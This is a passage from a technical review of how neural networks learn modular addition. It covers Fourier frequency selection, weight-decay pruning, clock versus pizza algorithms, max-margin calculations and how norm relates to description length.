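Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs are an exception. McCracken and colleagues compared several architectures for moduli from 59 to 66, each trained on 90% of the addition table with 1,024 neurons per layer and the same L2 penalty. The networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs used all the available frequencies, about half as many as the modulus. Adding a second hidden layer reduced the number to a few, as did adding an embedding, a trainable table that turns each number into a list of 128 values before the neurons receive it.

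Transformers have embeddings, so this comparison reconciles Nanda and colleagues' results for a transformer with Morwani and colleagues' results for their networks. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why the number of frequencies drops.

Trained networks use some combinations of frequencies less often than others. In 100,000 runs with modulus 91, each frequency occurred about equally often overall, but networks that used frequency 2 were less likely to also use frequencies 1 or 4. This fits the margin calculation, where a frequency and its double both score the same wrong answer almost as high as the correct one. Networks with a single frequency were rare and appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings that worked.

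### Competition within each neuron

Neurons can settle on single frequencies long before the margin is anywhere near its maximum, because lowering the cross-entropy already raises the average class-weighted margin while the logits are still close to zero. He and colleagues followed a single neuron of a quadratic network during this stage, with the full table and very small starting weights. Let α be the height of one frequency in its input list, β the height in its output list, and D the mismatch between the phases (zero if they match). The heights then grow as follows:

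dα/dt ≈ 2p · α · β · cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D

At the same time, D moves towards zero. Each frequency has its own pair of equations, which the other frequencies do not affect.

The growth rate depends on the height itself, so a small lead quickly becomes a large one. If the phases match and α = √2 · β, the solution is β(t) = β₀/(1 − 2pβ₀t), where β₀ is the starting height. In this approximation β becomes infinite at a finite time. If a second frequency starts 10% lower, it has only grown tenfold by then. (Real growth slows down once the logits are no longer small.)

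He and colleagues call the competition between frequencies in a neuron a lottery, because the random starting weights determine which one wins. They proved that if all the frequencies start at the same height, the one with the smallest phase mismatch comes to dominate with high probability.

This competition explains why each neuron has a single frequency, but not why a network would use only a few. A network of best neurons has the same average class-weighted margin whether it uses one frequency or all of them, so the early stage doesn't push the network toward either. If each neuron's frequency is set independently, the number of frequencies is random. For p = 71 and 500 neurons, the chance that at least one of the 35 frequencies is missing would be about 1 in 56,000.

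The even spread that Morwani et al. observed is weak evidence for margin maximization, since independent random choices would produce much the same result. He et al. likewise found all 11 frequencies in a ReLU network with 512 neurons for p = 23. The margin that Morwani et al. measured is more specific evidence, because nothing about the early competition requires it to be near γ*.

The transformer needs a different explanation. If the frequencies of its 512 neurons were drawn independently from the 56 available, even one missing frequency would be unusual, but the network made little or no use of 51 of them. The neurons' frequencies must therefore be linked somehow.

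Kunin and colleagues describe one way frequencies can compete across a whole network. They trained quadratic networks with squared error, starting from very small weights, but represented each number as a shifted copy of a fixed pattern instead of a one-hot list. In one experiment with modulus 20 and 18 neurons, the pattern contained three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the frequencies one after another, from the largest coefficient to the smallest.

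Kunin and colleagues estimate that the waiting time for each frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its coefficient, so halving a coefficient makes the wait eight times as long. A one-hot encoding contains every frequency equally, so none has a head start, but a random embedding contains some more strongly than others. If the same rule applied to random embeddings, a coefficient 20% larger would shorten the wait by about 40%. A few frequencies could then lower the loss while the others were still small. But in their theory the remaining frequencies grow later, so a network with few frequencies would also need something that stops the others from growing.

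### Pruning by weight decay

Weight decay can do this. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, added it to the early equations. If the three waves in a neuron have matching phases and the same height x, their approximation becomes

dx/dt = Cx² − λx

where C is a positive constant and λ the strength of the weight decay. The wave grows only if x is greater than λ/C. Below this threshold, it shrinks to zero.

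Wang and colleagues tested this picture with 2,000 neurons and p = 113. They used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and trained on 80% of the table after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random answers. Most neurons shrank towards zero, while the few that grew had a dominant frequency. The outcome depended strongly on λ:

| Weight decay λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The network memorized all labels and failed on unseen pairs |
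| 0.0001 | It memorized the wrong labels but also solved unseen pairs |
| 0.0005 | It solved unseen pairs and ignored the wrong labels |
| 0.001 | It failed to learn |

A smaller test with p = 7 compared 50 neurons in a real network with the simplified equations, starting both from the same weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of them.

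He et al. saw pruning inside individual neurons. They trained a network on 75% of the addition table for p = 23, with strong weight decay. By about step 2,200, the network had memorized the training pairs, and each neuron already had a leading frequency mixed with weaker ones. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the leading one kept growing. The total weight norm grew until about step 10,000 and then fell. Most of the improvement on unseen pairs happened before the norm began to fall.

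Pruning of this kind makes neurons purer and can reduce their number, but it does not easily leave a network with few frequencies. If 100 neurons remained at p = 113 and their frequencies were independent, they would cover about 47 of the 56 frequencies. Only about five neurons could remain if the network were to have about five frequencies by chance, and that is too few to cancel the unwanted waves.

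### Training on part of the table

Partial data is unlikely to explain why the transformer used so few frequencies, even though it saw only 30% of the pairs and the experiments by Morwani and colleagues used all of them. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* also used 30% of the pairs, with strong weight decay, to train ReLU networks with 256 neurons, one-hot inputs and p = 97. Over 15 runs, the neurons' dominant frequencies were spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48. The paper pools the runs, so individual networks may have lacked some frequencies, but if each had used only a handful, the pooled distribution would probably be much less even.

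There is also a theoretical reason, which is that a network whose logits depend only on a + b − c has the same margin on every input pair. Removing pairs from the training set does not change that margin, so it cannot favour five frequencies over 56. Partial data can favour other kinds of networks, such as ones that memorize or ones that leave unwanted waves uncancelled on the missing pairs.

Mohamadi and colleagues' bound of roughly p^(5/3) training pairs does not depend on the number of frequencies either. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is about 2,600 pairs for p = 113, or 21% of the table, and this share falls as p grows.

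### What an L2 penalty does to the number of frequencies

Spreading the same output over more neurons raises a quadratic network's L2 norm, so constraining that norm can favour fewer frequencies. If each of F frequencies uses six equal neurons of the best kind, the margin at a fixed L2 norm is proportional to r/√F, where r is the fraction of γ* from the earlier table. For p = 113, the transformer's five frequencies give a margin 60% larger than all 56 do, but for p = 7, using all three frequencies is still best.

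But this effect is absent in ReLU networks, where splitting a neuron leaves the L2 norm unchanged. It therefore does not explain why the transformer, whose hidden layer uses ReLU, uses few frequencies. Its absence is also consistent with the results of Morwani and colleagues, whose one-hot ReLU networks used all frequencies under an L2 penalty.

An embedding changes what the L2 penalty measures, because the neurons' input lists become the product of two weight matrices, the embedding and the weights applied to it. For a given product, the smallest possible sum of the two matrices' squared entries is twice the sum of the product's singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches space in different directions. With F equally strong frequencies and evenly spread phases, the input lists have 2F equal singular values. If the overall size of the lists is fixed, the sum of these values is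 proportional to √F, so each additional frequency raises the penalty.

For a quadratic network with an embedding and a fixed number of equal neurons of the best kind, the squared L2 norm needed for a given margin is proportional to (F/r)^(2/5). The table compares three cases for p = 113.

| Frequencies F | Fraction of the largest margin r | F/r | Squared norm relative to five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
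| 1 | 0.0015 | 653 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 10 | 1 |
| 56 | 1 | 56 | 2.0 |

A network with five frequencies needs half the squared norm of one with all 56. As the number of frequencies falls further, the loss of margin eventually outweighs the benefit of using fewer, and a network with a single frequency needs the largest squared norm of the three. Because about log p frequencies are enough to keep a constant share of the margin, this trade-off should favour a number of frequencies that grows slowly with p, as McCracken and colleagues observed.

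On this account, networks with embeddings can use few frequencies and still maximize the margin, relative to a norm that includes the embedding. But the calculation assumes a quadratic activation and does not cover a second hidden layer, which also reduced the number of frequencies. Early competition between frequencies may also contribute, since all neurons take their input from the same embedding and can all use a frequency that is strong there. Training networks with an embedding on the full table without weight decay would help separate the two explanations. If they still used only a few frequencies, weight decay could not be the cause.

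### The same features without a neural network

Fourier features also appear in a method that has no neurons and no weight decay. In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), Neil Mallinar, Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues taught modular arithmetic to recursive feature machines. These start from a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input by comparing it with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. The method then repeats three steps:

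1. Fit the kernel machine to the training data by solving a system of linear equations.
2. Calculate how strongly its predictions respond to changes in each input coordinate, and average the products of these responses over the training examples. The result is a matrix that shows which combinations of coordinates matter.
3. Transform the inputs with this matrix and start again.

The training error is zero in every round, but accuracy on unseen inputs starts near zero and later jumps to 100%, much as in grokking. Meanwhile, the matrix develops circulant blocks, in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above. The discrete Fourier transform splits these blocks into separate frequencies. Mallinar and colleagues found the same structure in trained neural networks and argued that both methods use Fourier waves to add. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* cites the result as evidence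 that the algorithm can arise without gradient descent.

This is a serious objection to the claim that networks learn Fourier features because of the margin. If a method that never minimizes the weight norm finds matching features, something other than the margin may produce them in both cases. The symmetry of the addition table under shifts is an obvious candidate, since waves are the functions that keep their form when shifted.

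Wang and colleagues' analysis supports this view. They derived the waves from the statistics of the training data, without assuming that frequencies matter. They also applied the method to XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, using the numbers from 0 to 63. They predicted that the neurons would learn a particular set of patterns made of 1 and −1 instead of cosines, and these patterns emerged in training.

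A defender of the margin explanation can reply that symmetry does not select the solution by itself. A lookup network for the full table has the same symmetry, because shifting all its stored pairs gives the same network with its neurons in a different order. In the quadratic network, the margin favours waves over stored answers, because lookup neurons contribute much less to it than single-frequency neurons do.

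Recursive feature machines also involve norm minimization. When many functions fit the training data, fitting a kernel machine without a penalty gives the one with the smallest norm in the kernel's function space. This norm differs from the weight norm of a neural network, and the step that recalculates the matrix does not obviously minimize any norm. The reply therefore shows that the methods are similar but does not provide a proof that covers both.

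The margin theorem also makes predictions that recursive feature machines cannot test. It predicts that each neuron has one frequency, equal heights in its three lists and matching phases, but recursive feature machines have no neurons. A circulant matrix also doesn't have to be sparse, since it can contain all frequencies at once. In the setting where the theorem applies, Morwani and colleagues' experiments confirmed that each neuron has a single frequency and that the margin has the predicted size.

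Fourier features alone do not show that a network has a small weight norm or has maximized its margin. Early competition between frequencies can produce single-frequency neurons while the margin is still tiny, and recursive feature machines produce Fourier features without any network weights. To tell whether a network with periodic weights has maximized its margin, one has to measure the margin and compare it with the largest value that the architecture and the norm allow.

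## Are the clock and the pizza different algorithms, and which one has the larger margin?

A network that places its inputs on a circle can combine them by adding their angles (the clock algorithm) or by averaging their points (the pizza algorithm). The clock's logits depend only on a + b − c, like those of the max-margin networks in the theorem. The pizza's logits also depend on a − b, which makes some pairs of inputs harder than others and lowers the margin.

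### Adding angles or averaging points

Let ω = 2πk/p be the angle of one step on the circle of frequency k. The numbers a and b are then the points (cos ωa, sin ωa) and (cos ωb, sin ωb).

A clock multiplies their coordinates and combines the products by the addition formulas for cosine and sine, which gives the point for a + b. The dot product of this point with the point for each candidate c is the logit

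clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))

In a transformer, the products could come from attention, which forms weighted averages of the input vectors. The network computes the weights from the inputs, so attention multiplies one function of the inputs by another.

A pizza needs no products. The average of the two points is

cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2))

so its angle is half the angle of the sum, and the network only has to double it. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the two points lie at 257° and 206° and their average at 231°. Doubling gives 463°, which is a full turn plus 103°, the position of 2. (For some pairs the average points in exactly the opposite direction, but doubling turns the extra half turn into a full one.)

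Absolute values can do the doubling, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t. If x and y are the coordinates of the average, then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b))

Turning the axes by 45° gives the matching sine. Two ReLU neurons produce an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The dot product with the point for c is then

pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

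The pizza gets its name because all pairs with the same sum have their averages on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices. Zhong and colleagues, who discovered this method, also proved that any linear combination of the four coordinates that treats a and b alike contains the extra factor cos(ω(a − b)/2).

### Inputs on opposite sides of the circle

The extra factor is the length of the average. If a and b are exactly opposite each other on the circle, their average is at the centre and has no direction. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and at p = 59 the smallest factor is 0.027. In an exact pizza, the correct answer would still have the largest logit, because the factor shrinks all the logits equally. But in a real network, a bias or a leftover wave of fixed size can easily outweigh logits that small.

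Using several circles helps because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks mainly used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two inputs that differ by 26, the factor is 0.03 on the first circle, 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third. When the researchers kept only one circle in the network's embedding, accuracy dropped to 32.8%, with errors at particular values of a − b. With all three circles, accuracy was 91.4%.

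The network also contained a second kind of repair. Each of the three circles had a companion with twice its frequency, on which nearly opposite numbers almost coincide. Averaging the two points on the companion circle lets the network add the following term to the logits without any nonlinear step:

−cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

If a and b are opposite on the original circle, ω(a − b) is half a turn, and the term raises the correct answer's score where the pizza is weakest. The term equals −½ cos(ω(2a − c)) − ½ cos(ω(2b − c)), so it works by lowering the scores of the answers 2a and 2b.

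Removing the companion circles from the finished network only reduced accuracy from 100% to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these circles form early in training, when the main circles don't yet work well enough alone, and that weight decay later shrinks them.

### How to tell a clock from a pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of one-layer ReLU transformer, trained on 80% of the table for p = 59. One had standard attention. In the other, they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so that the network could only add the two embeddings before its ReLU layer. They used two measures:

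- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients. The logits of a pizza depend only on the sum of the embeddings, so its score is 100%. In a pure clock, the similarity for a given pair is cos(ω(a − b)), which averages to zero.
- **Distance irrelevance** is the typical spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is 0 for a pure pizza and close to 1 if a − b makes no difference.

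| | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The network with constant attention fits the pizza algorithm well on both measures. The standard network fits the clock algorithm less well, because its gradient symmetricity is well above zero.

The researchers then isolated each circle of the constant-attention network and compared its logits with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. The clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if the network followed the pizza algorithm exactly, so the 75% isn't evidence that the network also uses the clock algorithm.

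Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers that mixed constant and standard attention. The networks learned the pizza algorithm when attention was mostly constant and the clock algorithm when it was mostly standard. Wider networks needed a larger share of standard attention to learn the clock. Their explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does little for attention, which still multiplies whole vectors by single numbers. At a width of 1,024, they found a pizza even with fully standard attention, though only after several tries. They also saw a pizza-like pattern early in the training of a standard transformer, but it gradually disappeared.

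All these comparisons leave out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. In the others, the main directions of the embedding traced lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the researchers did not work out how these networks add.

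Some of the looping curves may be blends of two circles. The main directions were found by principal component analysis, which can't separate two circles of equal strength and may return a mixture of both. A mixture of two frequencies would look like a looping curve even if every neuron used only one of them.

### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

The formula with two absolute values shows that a ReLU layer can double an angle, but trained networks use many more neurons to do it. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined a constant-attention transformer with 512 neurons for p = 59. Nearly every neuron had one main frequency, and its output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase. Among neurons with the same main frequency, the phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle.

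Adding up such neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

To check this, we can substitute t = ω(a + b)/2 + φ. The second factor becomes cos(2t − ω(a + b − c)), and its sine part cancels by symmetry. This leaves cos(ω(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos t · cos 2t from −π/2 to π/2, the range where ReLU passes cos t. That integral is 2/3. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the network's approximation of the integral.

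For the four main frequencies of this network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also bounded the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input, but these bounds were much looser, between 48% and 70%. They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, and in those networks the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

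Their most surprising result was that the clock formula fitted the whole network's logits better than the pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though constant attention should produce a pizza. Splitting ReLU(x) into |x|/2 and x/2 explains this. The absolute-value part behaved as a pizza (R² = 0.99). The linear part carried a weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency, and this wave added the same term as Zhong and colleagues' companion circles.

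The factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| ranges from 0 to 1. If this repair subtracts 0.42 · cos(ω(a − b)), the result ranges only from 0.42 to 0.72. A pizza with a companion of the right strength is therefore close to a clock, although no part of the network multiplies a function of a by a function of b.

The two teams disagree about how much the companion waves matter in a trained network. The reason may be weight decay, which Zhong and colleagues set to 2 and Yip and colleagues set to 0.01. Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight decay removes the companion waves. If so, the waves should survive better at 0.01.

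### The same neurons in both architectures

The strongest challenge to the distinction comes from Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They build on the finding by McCracken and colleagues that, in clocks and pizzas alike, the input to a typical neuron of the first ReLU layer is a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂)

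By the addition formula, this equals

2 · cos((ω(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)/2) · cos((ω(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂)/2)

The first cosine is the pizza's extra factor, shifted by the difference between the neuron's phases. Every such neuron barely responds at some value of a − b. If φ₁ = φ₂ in all neurons, this value is the same for all of them and the network is a pizza. If the phase differences are spread evenly, these values are too, and the extra factor averages out to a constant across neurons. The logits are then those of a clock, although no neuron receives the sum of the angles as input.

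Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues express the same contrast geometrically. They take all neurons of one frequency and plot their inputs for every pair (a, b). With equal phases, the points lie on a flat disc with the coordinates

(cos ωa + cos ωb, sin ωa + sin ωb)

With independent phases, they lie on a torus, the surface of a ring, with the coordinates

(cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb, sin ωb)

Adding the torus's coordinates in pairs flattens it into the disc. The clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, would instead give a circle with coordinates cos ω(a + b) and sin ω(a + b). Neurons of this form can't produce that circle, because a wave in a + b can't be written as a function of a plus a function of b.

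To find out which shape occurs, the researchers trained 703 networks of each of four kinds: transformers with standard attention, transformers with constant attention, networks that add the two embeddings, and networks that concatenate them. For each neuron, they recorded the input pair (a, b) to which it responds most strongly. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly to a pair with a = b. In the first three kinds, the pairs for most neurons were on or near the line a = b, so their phases were nearly equal. Only the networks that concatenate the embeddings had widely varying phases and formed a torus. The researchers also found the same disc in both a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published.

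This refutes the original account of the clock, in which attention adds the angles and the ReLU layer receives the finished sum, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of transformer are identical. A few neurons in the standard transformers contained a wave in a + b, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. A circle also appeared in later layers of deeper networks.

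Gradient symmetricity, the first of Zhong and colleagues' two measures, still separates the clock from the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed both measures on their own networks and compared the results with a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. The statistic between standard and constant attention was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference in their table. They nevertheless conclude that the two are very close under all metrics.

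The clock and the pizza are therefore better seen as two ends of a range than as separate algorithms. A network's place in the range depends on how much the phase differences vary between its neurons, how strong its companion waves are and how much attention contributes. The margin depends on the logits, which can still differ considerably along this range.

### Equal phases halve the margin

The quadratic network of the margin theorem allows an exact comparison of the clock and the pizza. The comparison here is a calculation based on that theorem, not a published result. Morwani and colleagues show that every neuron of a max-margin network must satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, but φ₁ − φ₂ can take any value in each neuron.

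Take neurons of the best kind with height λ, and spread the sums φ₁ + φ₂ evenly so that the other unwanted waves cancel. The average output per neuron is then

λ³ · cos²((ω(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)/2) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

This is a pizza with a square in place of the absolute value. If half the neurons have a phase difference of 0 and the other half a phase difference of π, their squared factors are cos²(ω(a − b)/2) and sin²(ω(a − b)/2). These add up to 1, so the dependence on a − b cancels. Tian's solution with six neurons per frequency has this structure. Its clock-like logits come from adding two pizzas of three neurons each, and each pizza is strongest where the other is weakest.

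If φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, there is no second group. Writing cos²(ω(a − b)/2) as ½ + ½ cos(ω(a − b)) and applying the addition formula gives

λ³ · [½ cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(ω(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(ω(2b − c))]

The last two terms cause the false peaks at 2a and 2b in He and colleagues' networks, which use one list for both inputs.

Now include all frequencies with equal weight, and let Λ be the sum of λ³ over the neurons of one frequency. Added over all frequencies, a cosine is p/2 higher at its peak than anywhere else. For a ≠ b, the logits therefore exceed those of an ordinary wrong answer by these amounts:

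| Answer | Phase differences 0 and π | Equal phases |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | pΛ/4 | pΛ/4 |
| 2a and 2b | 0 | pΛ/8 |
| All others | 0 | 0 |

The margin is pΛ/4 in the first network and pΛ/8 in the second. (If a = b, the second network's three peaks coincide and the gap is pΛ/2, so these pairs don't determine its margin.) The neurons in both networks have the same lengths, so the networks have the same L2,3 norm. The first network reaches the largest possible margin, γ*, and the second reaches exactly half of it.

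For p = 7 and a norm of 1, Λ is about 0.0098. The logits for 5 + 4, in units of Λ, are:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase differences 0 and π | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Equal phases | −0.5 | 0.375 | 1.25 | 0.375 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correct answer is 2. The false peaks are at 3 (2 × 5 = 10 ≡ 3 mod 7) and 1 (2 × 4 = 8 ≡ 1 mod 7). The gap is 1.75Λ = 0.0171 in the first row, which agrees with the theorem, and 0.875Λ = 0.0086 in the second.

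Companion waves can recover part of the loss here too. A neuron can lower the scores of 2a and 2b if its input lists contain a constant and a wave of frequency 2k, and its output list contains a wave of frequency k. The best neurons of this type lower the false peaks by √2 · γ* per unit of cubed length. If they make up 26% of the sum of cubed lengths, the false peaks disappear and the margin rises from 50% to about 74% of γ*. The logits are then those of a clock, even though each neuron still has identical input lists for a and b. Some other design with identical input lists might do better, but none can reach γ*. By the theorem, reaching it requires every neuron to have a single frequency, and the two input phases of each such neuron would be equal.

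### What is known for ReLU networks

No theorem seems to identify the max-margin solution for ReLU networks with a shared embedding, the setting in which the dispute about clocks and pizzas arose. The closest results are weaker. Wang and colleagues show that ReLU neurons with single frequencies and independent phases give the correct answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* proves the same for networks built from cosines or square waves and calculates their expected margins, but does not compare them with every other network of the same norm. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) does cover ReLU networks with a shared embedding, and proves that their width must grow in proportion to the number of inputs to add exactly, whereas two neurons are enough with a sine activation. These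 results concern what a network can compute and don't establish which solution has the largest margin.

We can still compare the two designs for ReLU neurons with cosine weights. With equal phases, the false peaks at 2a and 2b are a third as high as the correct one when p is large, so the margin is two thirds of what evenly spread phase differences would give. Equal phases reduce the margin less here than they do with the quadratic activation. The nearly square waves in trained networks suggest that cosine weights may not be the best choice for ReLU.

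The embedding also affects the comparison, because the L2 penalty includes its weights. If a network concatenates two embeddings from one shared table, each neuron can use the same circle at two different phases. Varied phases need no extra embedding directions, and they give the larger margin. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found varied phases in these networks.

However, if each input has its own table and the network adds the two embeddings, the neurons need four directions per frequency instead of two to vary their phases. For the quadratic activation, the earlier calculation for networks with an embedding implies that the norm added by the extra directions exactly offsets the doubled margin, so both designs need the same norm. For ReLU, varying the phases lowers the squared norm by only about 4%.

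Zhong and colleagues also tried separate tables and got roughly the same results as with a shared one. In their transformers, the two sets of embeddings often lined up. Networks with separate tables can vary their phases, but doing so does little or nothing to lower the norm.

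## Is the network of smallest norm also the shortest program for modular addition?

The answer depends on what the program has to produce. If it only has to give the right answers, the shortest program is the same for every correct network. If it has to print the weights, the shortest programs for very different networks have the same length up to a constant. If it has to list the neurons one by one, the network with the shortest description has a much larger norm than the max-margin network. The program most people would write, which adds the numbers and subtracts p when necessary, has an enormous norm when implemented as a network with one hidden layer.

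### What the program has to produce

Every correct network computes the same p × p table of answers, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity can't distinguish a Fourier circuit from a lookup network, or any correct network from another. That complexity is tiny, because the expression (a+b)%p has only seven characters, or 56 bits, and the value of p adds a few more bits. It can still distinguish addition from other tables that agree with it on the training pairs.

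We can instead look for the shortest program that prints a network's weights. The program for the max-margin network can loop over the frequencies and print eight neurons for each. A single-frequency network doesn't need that loop. The program for a lookup network can loop over all pairs (a, b), compute a + b modulo p, and print neurons that store the result. Each program takes a few lines, plus the value of p and the number of digits to print. The lengths differ by perhaps a few dozen characters, and another programming language could reverse their order, so Kolmogorov complexity does not rank these networks.

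Only a few of the networks with the smallest norm have short programs. In a max-margin network, we can shift the phases of a frequency's eight neurons by any angle α in u, any angle β in v and α + β in w without changing the logits or the norm. For p = 59, the 29 frequencies give 58 free angles. If we pick these angles at random and write each with 16 bits, the shortest program for the weights will almost certainly be about 900 bits longer than if the phases followed a simple rule.

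A program that uses only some of the frequencies must also specify which ones. Specifying the five that Nanda and colleagues' transformer mainly used takes about 22 bits, whereas an instruction to use all 56 takes almost none.

An encoding that lists the neurons one by one does give a clear ranking, because its length is roughly proportional to their number. At p = 59, the network with one frequency needs 8 neurons, the max-margin network from the proof needs 232, and a lookup network needs 6,962. (Tian's groups of six would bring the two Fourier networks down to 6 and 174.)

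### The norm of a lookup network

The quadratic lookup network that Morwani and colleagues constructed has two neurons for each pair (a, b) with answer r. In the first neuron, u is 1 at a, v is 1 at b, w is 1/4 at r, and all other weights are zero. The second is the same except that the signs of v and w are flipped.

Their squares cancel as in the eight-neuron construction, so together they add 1 to the logit of r for the stored pair and nothing for any other input. The full network therefore has a margin of 1. The construction works for any table.

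As written, its normalized margin is about 0.169/p². We can improve this by giving all three nonzero weights of a neuron the same size t. Each neuron then has length √3 · t, and each pair of neurons produces a logit of 4t³. With 2p² neurons, an L2,3 norm of 1 requires

2p² · (√3 · t)³ = 1

so the margin is

4t³ = 2/(3√3 · p²) ≈ 0.385/p²

Dividing by γ* gives √2 · (p − 1)/p^1.5, the fraction of the largest margin that the lookup network reaches. (For modular addition, the first neuron of each pair is enough. Every answer appears once in each row and column of the table, so the leftover squares raise all the wrong answers equally. This halves the number of neurons to 3,481 at p = 59 and leaves the normalized margin unchanged.)

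### A different order for norm and neuron count

The table compares the three networks at p = 59. The last column gives the L2,3 norm that each needs to reach a margin of 1. These figures are calculations from the theorem and the constructions, not published results.

| Network | Neurons | Fraction of the largest margin | Norm at margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency | 8 | 0.0056 | 66 |
| All frequencies | 232 | 1 | 12 |
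| Lookup | 6,962 | 0.18 | 21 |

The single-frequency network has the fewest neurons but the largest norm, larger even than that of the lookup network, which has hundreds of times as many neurons. This is true for every prime from p = 7 upwards, and the difference grows with p, because the lookup network's fraction falls like 1/√p and the single-frequency network's like 1/p². Training seems to rarely produce this smallest circuit, since McCracken and colleagues rarely found networks with a single frequency.

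A network that uses a few well-chosen frequencies does well on both norm and program length. At p = 113, a quadratic network using the transformer's five frequencies would need 40 neurons and would reach 48% of the largest possible margin, compared with 13% for a lookup network.

The lookup network also bounds how much norm a network can save by using the structure of addition. Fitting a table of random answers never takes a larger norm than the lookup network's, so structure can raise the margin by a factor of at most about 0.7√p. At a fixed margin, it can therefore reduce the norm by at most the cube root of that factor.

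| p | Bits to write down a random table | Norm of lookup network relative to smallest norm for addition |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20,500 | 1.8 |
| 113 | 87,000 | 2.0 |
| 10,007 | 1.3 billion | 4.1 |

A difference of more than a billion bits in description length thus corresponds to at most a factor of about four in norm. A lower-norm network for random tables would reduce that factor further.

The comparison assumes a quadratic activation, one-hot inputs, the full table and the L2,3 norm. Under the ordinary L2 norm, which penalizes the use of many neurons, the lookup network and the single-frequency network have almost the same normalized margin at p = 59. The network with all frequencies still has the largest margin, about thirty times that of either, but the order of the other two depends on the norm.

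### When the training set is small

A lookup network for N training pairs needs only 2N neurons, and the same calculation gives it a normalized margin of 0.385/N on those pairs. The network with all frequencies keeps the margin γ* however many pairs we remove. The lookup network therefore has the smaller norm if

N < √2 · √p · (p − 1)

which is about √2 · p^1.5. For p = 59 this is 630 pairs, or 18% of the table, and for p = 113 it is the 1,680 pairs mentioned earlier. The share falls as p grows.

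The true limit may be higher, because there are ways to memorize with a smaller norm. If no two training pairs share a number in the same position, one neuron per pair is enough and the margin doubles. Below the limit, a preference for small norm favors the lookup network over the short program, even though the lookup network's logits are all zero on unseen pairs and so don't predict their sums.

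Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind predicted and tested a threshold of this kind in transformers. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), they call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. If each additional training pair increases the norm needed by the memorizing circuit but not by the generalizing one, as Nanda and colleagues had supposed, there should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Above that size, weight decay gradually shifts weight norm from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one, and they propose this shift as the explanation of grokking.

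To measure memorization alone, the researchers trained one-layer transformers for p = 113 on random answers. To measure generalization alone, they used large training sets and kept only networks in which the Fourier circuit accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones. This norm also varied a good deal between runs. They suggest that the choice of frequencies may matter, which would fit the margin calculations.

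They then took networks that had learned the full table and continued training them on a small part of it. Below a certain dataset size, the networks lost the ability to answer unseen pairs, although the training set contained nothing new. They call this ungrokking. The transition was sharp and happened at nearly the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay, as they had predicted.

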